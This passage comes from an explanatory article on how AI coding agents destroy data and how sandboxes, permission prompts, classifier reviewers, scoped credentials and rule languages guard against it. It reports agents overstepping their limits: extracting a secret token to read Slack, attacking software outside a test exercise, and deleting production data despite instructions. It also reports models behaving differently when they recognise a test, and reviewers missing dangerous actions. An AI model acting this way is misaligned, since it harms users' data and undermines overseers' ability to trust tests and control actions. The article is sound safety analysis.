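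OpenAI reports 73 flags at level 3 for GPT-5.6 Sol, or 0.135 percent of tasks, and 34 for Astra, or 0.063 percent. Astra's rate, about one task in 1,600, is far below the rates in Qu and colleagues' scenarios. The count covers much more than destructive actions, and none of the four examples OpenAI describes involves deleted data. In one, Astra was looking into duplicate notifications when it extracted a service's secret token and used it to read Slack messages. The count also misses anything an agent may have done earlier in a task, because the replay covers only the last turn.

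### From a failure rate to a lost file

Even a very low rate can lead to a loss if an agent runs enough commands. Suppose an agent destroys something valuable once in every 10,000 commands that are capable of destroying data, and runs 200 such commands a day. The rate is invented, and the calculation assumes that each command is independent of the others. The chance of at least one loss after *d* days is:

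1 − (1 − 1/10,000)^(200*d*)

| Time | Commands | Chance of at least one loss |
|---|---:|---:|
| One day | 200 | 2.0% |
| One week | 1,400 | 13.1% |
| Five weeks | 7,000 | 50.3% |
| One year | 73,000 | 99.9% |

A loss becomes more likely than not on day 35. A company with 100 such agents would have an 86 percent chance of a loss on the first day.

Real failures probably come in clusters. An agent that has misunderstood where it is may run ten bad commands in a row, then none for months. For the same average rate, clustering makes a loss less likely in any given week but larger when it happens.

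A perfect score does not prove that an agent's failure rate is zero. If an agent gets through *n* independent cases without a failure, its true failure rate could still plausibly be as high as about 3/*n*, the usual 95 percent limit. With 300 cases, that is 1 percent. Ruling out a rate of one in 10,000 would take about 30,000 cases without a failure. OpenAI does not say how many cases are behind Astra's 0.0 percent for destructive actions.

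### When a model recognises a test

A model that suspects it is being tested may behave more carefully than it would in real use. In the replayed Codex tasks, Astra's written reasoning showed awareness of being evaluated in 9.6 percent of cases and GPT-5.6 Sol's in 2.8 percent, compared with 0.76 percent in the original sessions. OpenAI therefore repeated its comparison using only tasks in which neither model showed this awareness, and Astra still had about 57 percent fewer level 3 flags than Sol. This makes it less likely that awareness explains the difference, but a model can recognise a test without mentioning it in its written reasoning.

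Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, found much higher rates of evaluation awareness in its own scenarios. Astra expressed awareness of being tested in 41.1 percent of samples at one reasoning setting and 50.6 percent at the highest. Apollo concluded that low rates of misbehaviour in its tests were not substantial evidence about the model either way. Anthropic also noted some concerning hints about evaluation awareness in Claude Opus 4.8.

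Awareness of being tested can also make a model more reckless, if it decides that nothing real is at stake. The UK AI Security Institute gave Astra difficult hacking exercises in a simulated environment where internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. Astra attacked software projects outside the exercise in 60 of 499 runs, and in 2 of 500 when the instructions ruled out internet access more explicitly. It often considered that the environment might be simulated, but the institute could not tell how much this influenced its actions. If Astra attacked only when it had correctly recognized a simulation, the test would overstate the danger. But in earlier security incidents, models from other developers wrongly described parts of a real environment as simulated before they acted outside their limits.

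### When a simulator gets a command wrong

A simulator can make the same mistakes as a softbot's operators. If it fails to track an existing file `b`, it may report `mv a b` as a successful rename when the command would have overwritten `b`, and a judge who sees only that report will record no damage. A simulator can also invent a valuable file that a real directory would not contain, which can lead the judge to record damage that would not have happened.

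The recent accidents would be hard to simulate because a simulator built on a model similar to the agent's might well make the same errors. The script that deleted 48,218 live files, for example, mishandled Windows junctions.

OpenAI reduced this problem in its replay by letting the simulator run code in a reconstructed copy of the workspace. It then showed GPT-5.6 Sol pairs of real and simulated sessions and asked it to pick the real one. GPT-5.6 Sol picked Astra's simulated session 42.6 percent of the time, fairly close to the 50 percent expected if it could not tell them apart. However, a session can look realistic and still show the wrong files surviving.

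Qu and colleagues avoided this weakness by running each agent in a container with real files that it could actually delete. Their directories were small, though, so an agent could behave well among five files without having to deal with an old state file or a folder that links to another location.

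## Sandboxes and permission gates compared with harm reasoning

Weld and Etzioni put their protection inside the planner, whereas the companies that sell coding agents put much of theirs outside the agent, partly because even well-trained models still occasionally take destructive actions. A sandbox is a limit that the operating system enforces on what a process can read, write or reach over the network. A permission gate requires a person, a rule or another model to approve an action before it runs.

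### File and network sandboxes

A file sandbox checks the location of each file that a process tries to change. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* (2025) describes one for Claude Code that lets the agent change files in its working directory but not elsewhere. The operating system applies the same limit to every script or program that the agent's command starts, so a clean-up script can't delete files outside the project, even if neither the agent nor the user has read it.

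A network sandbox checks where a connection is going. Claude Code's connections pass through a proxy, a separate program that allows approved domains and asks the user about new ones. Codex keeps commands off the network by default, according to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*. For its own use of Codex, OpenAI allows expected destinations, blocks unwanted ones and requires approval for unfamiliar ones. Checking only the destination does not distinguish a request to list a hosting company's databases from a request to delete one.

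The agent can still do a lot of damage inside the working directory. To reduce this, Codex makes the `.git` folder, which holds a project's saved history, read-only. In a folder without version control, it recommends read-only access to everything.

In Claude Cowork, Anthropic's agent for general office work, a folder can be read-only, read-write, or "read-write-no-delete", according to the company's *How we contain Claude across products*. The last setting would stop an agent from deleting a paper, though presumably not from erasing its contents.

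### Allow and deny lists

An allow list contains commands the agent may run without asking, and a deny list contains commands it may not run. Many entries on these lists are rules that match the start of a command's text. Such rules are quick to check and always give the same answer for the same command, but a rule for `rm` treats `rm core-dump` and `rm thesis.tex` alike. A rule that allows every command starting with `python` allows anything a Python program can do, including deleting a directory.

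In June 2026, 49.5 percent of active Claude Code users on the command line had written a rule that allowed some shell commands, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Many of these rules covered whole programming languages, which Anthropic considers almost the same as allowing everything. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) found that a sizable minority of Codex users inside OpenAI had allowed all commands starting with `python`.

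### Approval by a person

A person can consider facts that a sandbox does not account for, such as a thesis having no other copy, but they must understand the command. Anthropic gives the example of `find . -name "*.tmp" -exec rm {} \;`, which deletes everything whose name ends in `.tmp` below the current directory. Anthropic did not expect Cowork's users to judge such commands, so it relied on a virtual machine to limit what the agent could reach.

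The person answering permission prompts must also pay attention. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users accepted 93 percent of prompts, and the company's August 2026 figure was 97 percent. These rates don't prove carelessness, because a perfect reviewer would approve 97 percent of prompts if 97 percent were harmless.

An experiment by Anthropic gives stronger evidence. A research firm recruited 1,053 paid testers for a coding study. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt was replaced with a clearly dangerous command, which would not run even if the tester approved it. Only 143 testers, or 13.6 percent, refused. The refusal rate was about 17 percent early in a session and about 5 percent after 50 or more prompts. Anthropic's automatic check blocked 89 percent of the same commands.

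The testers were not risking their own files, so real users might be more careful. Anthropic also published the results while promoting the automatic check. In its usage data, people rejected 39 percent of the plans that Claude Code showed them, which suggests that they do examine some requests.

Weld and Etzioni conjectured that users would find a vigilant agent, meaning one that stops people's mistakes, "extremely annoying". An approval prompt is meant to let the user stop the agent's mistakes instead, but it also interrupts the user.

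They expected prompts to annoy users but did not discuss how that might affect safety. Users who get tired of prompts may approve them without reading them, or turn them off. A quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start with permission checks bypassed.

Sandboxing can reduce this fatigue because the agent doesn't have to ask about every action inside the boundary. In Anthropic's internal use, it cut permission prompts by 84 percent. If attention falls as prompts accumulate, users may examine the remaining prompts more carefully, although the reduction alone doesn't show that they do.

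### Approval by a second model

Another way to reduce permission prompts is to have a second model review the agent's actions. Claude Code calls this auto mode, and in August 2026 Anthropic began making it the default for new sessions on several plans.

Auto mode lets the agent read files and edit those in the project without review, since version control can usually reverse an edit. Most other actions, including shell commands, go to a classifier, a model that allows or blocks each one. The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's commands. Anthropic removes the agent's explanations because they could sway the classifier. It also removes the output of earlier commands, where an attacker might have planted instructions.

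The classifier first makes a quick yes-or-no decision. If that decision is to block, the model reasons about the action before deciding again.

| Test | Error measured | Quick decision only | Full process |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| 10,000 real actions by Anthropic staff's agents | False alarms | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| 52 real overeager actions | Misses | 6.6% | 17% |
| 1,000 synthetic data leaks | Misses | 1.8% | 5.7% |

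The second decision removes most false alarms but lets through more of the dangerous actions. The 17 percent figure comes from about nine misses in 52 cases, so the true rate could plausibly be from 9 to 30 percent.

Suppose one action in 1,000 is dangerous and these error rates hold. In 10,000 actions, the classifier would stop about eight of the ten dangerous ones and raise about 40 false alarms, so only one block in six would be correct. This is tolerable because the agent can usually try another method after a false alarm. If the classifier blocks three actions in a row or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user.

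In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but wrongly treated the user as having agreed to it. A request to "clean up the PR" (a proposed set of code changes) does not clearly permit a force-push, which can overwrite a project's shared history. The classifier has to work out what the user's words cover, as the softbot did with Mitchell.

Machine Heart's *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* summarises an outside test that had much worse results, with a miss rate of 81 percent across 128 ambiguous operations scenarios. Many of the risky changes were file edits that the classifier never reviewed. The scenarios focused on cases where permission was unclear, so this is not a miss rate for ordinary work.

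#### What Codex's reviewer sees

Codex combines its sandbox with a similar reviewer. Trębacz and colleagues report that in a typical set of 10,000 actions inside OpenAI, 9,280 stayed in the sandbox and ran without review. The other 720 went to the reviewer, and each would have interrupted someone under manual approval. The reviewer approved 713 and denied seven. Codex found a safer alternative for four of the denied actions and asked the user about the other three.

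In a separate test, the reviewer denied 90.3 percent of synthetic overeager actions. But it reviews only actions that need approval, such as those that would cross the sandbox boundary. If the papers are inside the workspace, `rm -r papers` can run without review.

#### Explicit orders

These reviewers also treat a user's orders differently than a dont-disturb constraint does. Codex's reviewer may approve a risky action if the user explicitly requested it, whereas Weld and Etzioni wanted their agent to refuse a harmful order. Anthropic's "hard denies" are closer to their rule. These are categories of action, such as sending secrets outside the company, that auto mode should never approve. To carry out such an action, the user must leave auto mode or run the command personally.

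Anthropic has also started giving the classifier some facts about the machine. Before a command such as `git reset --hard`, which can discard uncommitted changes, the classifier receives the repository's current status. As with `mv a b`, it can't tell from the text alone what the command will destroy.

Neither company presents its reviewer as a guarantee. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves.

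### Separate credentials for production

When an agent has its own credentials, the service that receives a request decides what the agent may do. For example, a database rejects a deletion from an agent with a read-only account, whether the agent misread an order, chose the wrong target or followed a stranger's instruction.

A system can also keep the user's real credentials from the agent. In Claude Code on the web, a proxy holds the user's GitHub token and the agent has a more limited credential. When the agent pushes changes, the proxy checks that they are going only to the permitted branch before adding the real token. Codex's cloud service makes secrets available while it installs software, then removes them before the agent starts.

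Separate credentials prevent actions outside the agent's assigned permissions, but an agent whose job is to update customer records needs permission to change them and could still update the wrong ones. Separate credentials also offer little protection if the agent can find a more powerful token in another file, as happened at PocketOS.

### Backups the agent cannot reach

A backup lets the user recover after an agent does damage, provided that the agent's account cannot delete or overwrite the backup. It doesn't inspect or block the agent's actions. Codex's read-only `.git` folder serves as a small backup. If the agent deletes `paper.tex` from the workspace, the user can restore the last version saved in `.git`.

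Changes made since that version may be lost, so OpenAI advises users to save versions frequently. Restoring a backup also cannot undo a leak or an outage.

### Rules checked before each tool call

Two rule languages from 2025 are the closest modern equivalents of dont-disturb. Both let people write standing rules that ordinary software checks before an agent acts.

#### Progent

*Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) controls which tools an agent may use and with what arguments. A rule might allow messages only to `alice`. Rules that forbid an action take priority over rules that allow it, and Progent blocks any call that no rule covers. The agent normally receives an error message explaining the block, so it can try something else.

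A language model writes the rules for each task and proposes changes as the agent learns more. Let *A*(*P*) be the set of tool calls that the current policy *P* allows, and *P*′ the proposed policy. Progent accepts the change automatically only if:

*A*(*P*′) ⊆ *A*(*P*)

The symbol ⊆ means that the old policy already allowed everything the new one allows. A solver, a program that checks logical formulas, tests whether this is true. Any change that adds a permission needs approval.

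Suppose a user asks an agent controlled by Progent to carry out the tasks in Alice's e-mail. At first, the policy allows only a search for that e-mail. In it, Alice asks for a summary on the chat service Slack, so someone must approve the agent's use of Slack. When the agent learns the user's Slack name, Progent can automatically limit messages to that name. If another e-mail contains a planted instruction to forward the inbox, someone would again have to approve permission to send mail.

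Progent reduced the attack success rate from 39.9 to 1.0 percent on the AgentDojo benchmark and from 70.3 to 3.9 percent on another, ASB. In these tests, Shi and colleagues had Progent approve every new permission automatically, to represent a careless user. The low rates therefore result from the rules that the model wrote, not from any refusal to add permissions.

These tests measured attacks, not accidental deletions. Shi and colleagues acknowledge that Progent cannot prevent harm that uses only the permissions a task needs. An agent told to free disk space may need `rm`, and that permission could also let it delete the papers. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) adds that Progent's guarantees depend on the quality of hand-written rules, which people can easily get wrong.

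#### AgentSpec

Wang, Poskitt and Sun (2025), in *AgentSpec*, use rules with three parts: an event that triggers the rule, conditions to check, and a response. The response can stop the agent, ask the user, run a chosen action, or have the model reconsider. Someone could write the backup rule in this notation:

```
rule @keep_a_backup
trigger PythonREPL
check
    deletes_file
    !has_current_backup
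enforce
    user_inspection
end
```

`PythonREPL` is the tool that runs the agent's code, and the exclamation mark means "not". The two conditions in this example are invented, and a programmer would have to supply a function for each. The function for `deletes_file` would have to determine which files a piece of code will delete, which is largely the same problem as listing the effects in an operator.

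The rule could instead respond by running an archive command, which resembles evasion in Weld and Etzioni's test. But whoever writes the rule has to choose that remedy in advance, whereas a planner can search for a safe way to reach the goal.

Wang and colleagues gave a coding agent 750 risky instructions. The agent tried to run code in 422 cases, and the rules flagged 333 of those programs. The 58 programs in two of the categories did not contain the intended fault, and excluding them gives a detection rate of 91 percent. The researchers had written the rules from the dataset's own descriptions of the risks, which probably raised the detection rate.

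Rules that OpenAI's o1 model wrote from 75 examples caught 87.26 percent of the risky code in the remaining cases. The results don't show whether such rules would stop a softbot from deleting sensitive files, which is its main danger, because the agent declined to run any code in all 30 tests of that kind and the rules had nothing to check.

### The disk-use order under both approaches

Suppose a coding agent is trying to free space on a disk that is 94 percent full. Its workspace contains a core dump, which is backed up on tape, and some papers, which are not, and it decides to delete both. Sandboxes, permission gates and harm reasoning would each handle this decision differently.

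| Protection | Deleting the core dump | Deleting the papers |
|---|---|---|
| Sandbox with a writable workspace | Allows | Allows |
| Folder with deletion turned off | Blocks | Blocks |
| List that allows `rm` | Allows | Allows |
| List that forbids `rm` | Blocks | Blocks |
| Approval by a person | Probably allows | Depends on the person's attention |
| Codex's reviewer | Does not review | Does not review |
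| Claude Code's classifier | May allow | May block |
| dont-disturb constraint | Allows | Blocks until the papers are on tape |

The sandbox works as designed but doesn't protect the papers, because permission to write to their directory also lets the agent delete them. Making the directory read-only would protect them, but the agent could then no longer edit them.

Claude Code's classifier can consider whether an order to free space covers the papers, but it doesn't receive the output of earlier commands, so it may have no information about which files are on tape. The dont-disturb test uses that information. It allows the first deletion and, if the tape has room, leads the planner to archive the papers before the second.

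The test fails if its description of a command is wrong. Suppose the planning operator for a program called `tidy-disk` lists one effect, deleting files in `/tmp`, but the program also deletes old messages in the user's mail folder. The planner finds no conflict with the backup constraint and runs the program.

A sandbox that lets the agent write only to the project and `/tmp` would prevent the loss of the mail. It doesn't need a description of `tidy-disk`, because it checks each file the program tries to change. If the program deleted papers inside the project instead, neither the sandbox nor the harm test would stop it, and the user would need a backup.

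### The case for combining them

The main advantage of harm reasoning is that it can distinguish a useful deletion from a harmful one. It can also find a safer method before the agent acts. But it depends on descriptions of every command, and a coding agent can write new programs that may lack them.

A sandbox needs no such descriptions, and it still works when the agent has completely misunderstood its situation. But it applies the same boundary to every task. A tight boundary prevents the agent from doing useful work, while making the user's whole home directory writable leaves everything in it exposed.

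A sandbox and a harm test work well together because the sandbox can protect everything outside the project, while the harm test checks for irreversible changes inside it. A backup covers some of what both miss. Anthropic likewise argues that defences should overlap.

A second check adds less protection when it makes the same mistakes as the first. Suppose a harm test misses 10 percent of dangerous actions and a reviewer misses 17 percent. If their errors are independent, only 1.7 percent of dangerous actions get past both. If the reviewer misses everything the harm test misses, 10 percent still get through. Two checks that rely on similar models, or on the same wrong belief about a folder, may therefore protect less than their separate scores suggest.

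A coding agent could also use a sandbox to make harm reasoning easier. The harness could run a command on a copy of the project, as Cordon does with a whole task, and list the files that disappeared or changed. Before changing the originals, it could check whether the lost versions had backups. The harness would observe the command's effects instead of relying on a planner's predictions, so nobody would have to write an operator for `tidy-disk`. This method would work only for local files, since a test run that contacted a real database could cause the damage it was meant to detect.

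### Which barrier fits which cause

The recorded losses had different causes, and no single barrier would have stopped them all.

| Cause and case | Barrier most likely to have helped | Would a dont-disturb test have helped? |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong path: Antigravity, home directory | File sandbox limited to the project | Yes, if it tested the path the shell would use |
| False belief about a cloud deletion: PocketOS, DataTalks.Club | Credentials that could not delete production data | Yes, if the operator listed the loss of data and backups |
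| False belief about folders: the junctions | Sandbox with only the mirror writable | Only if the operator described junctions correctly |
| Ignored or lost instruction: Replit, OpenClaw | Read-only access, or a gate on every deletion | Yes, if a standing rule protected the data |
| Possibly misread order: Kiro | Approval by a second person and a narrower role | Perhaps, if a rule protected the running service |
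| Human error: GitLab | A recent, tested backup | No, because a person ran the command |

A sandbox is the simplest protection against wrong paths, because an agent clearing a project's cache does not need permission to delete a whole drive. In the junction case, the sandbox would have to check each file's real location, because a path inside the mirror could lead to the live project.

At PocketOS, a token limited to web domains would have stopped the deletion. A network sandbox might have stopped it too, unless the agent needed access to Railway for its work on the test environment. At DataTalks.Club, the agent's account could have been allowed to remove the duplicates but not the production database. Human approval was not enough there, because Grigorev had approved `terraform destroy`.

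Lemkin and Yue had both given their agents limits in plain English. A read-only database account would have enforced Lemkin's freeze even if the agent ignored it. Yue's agent needed to read her mail to suggest what to delete, but it did not need permission to delete anything until she replied. Software outside the model could have withheld that permission, which would have kept the limit in place even if a summary omitted her instruction.
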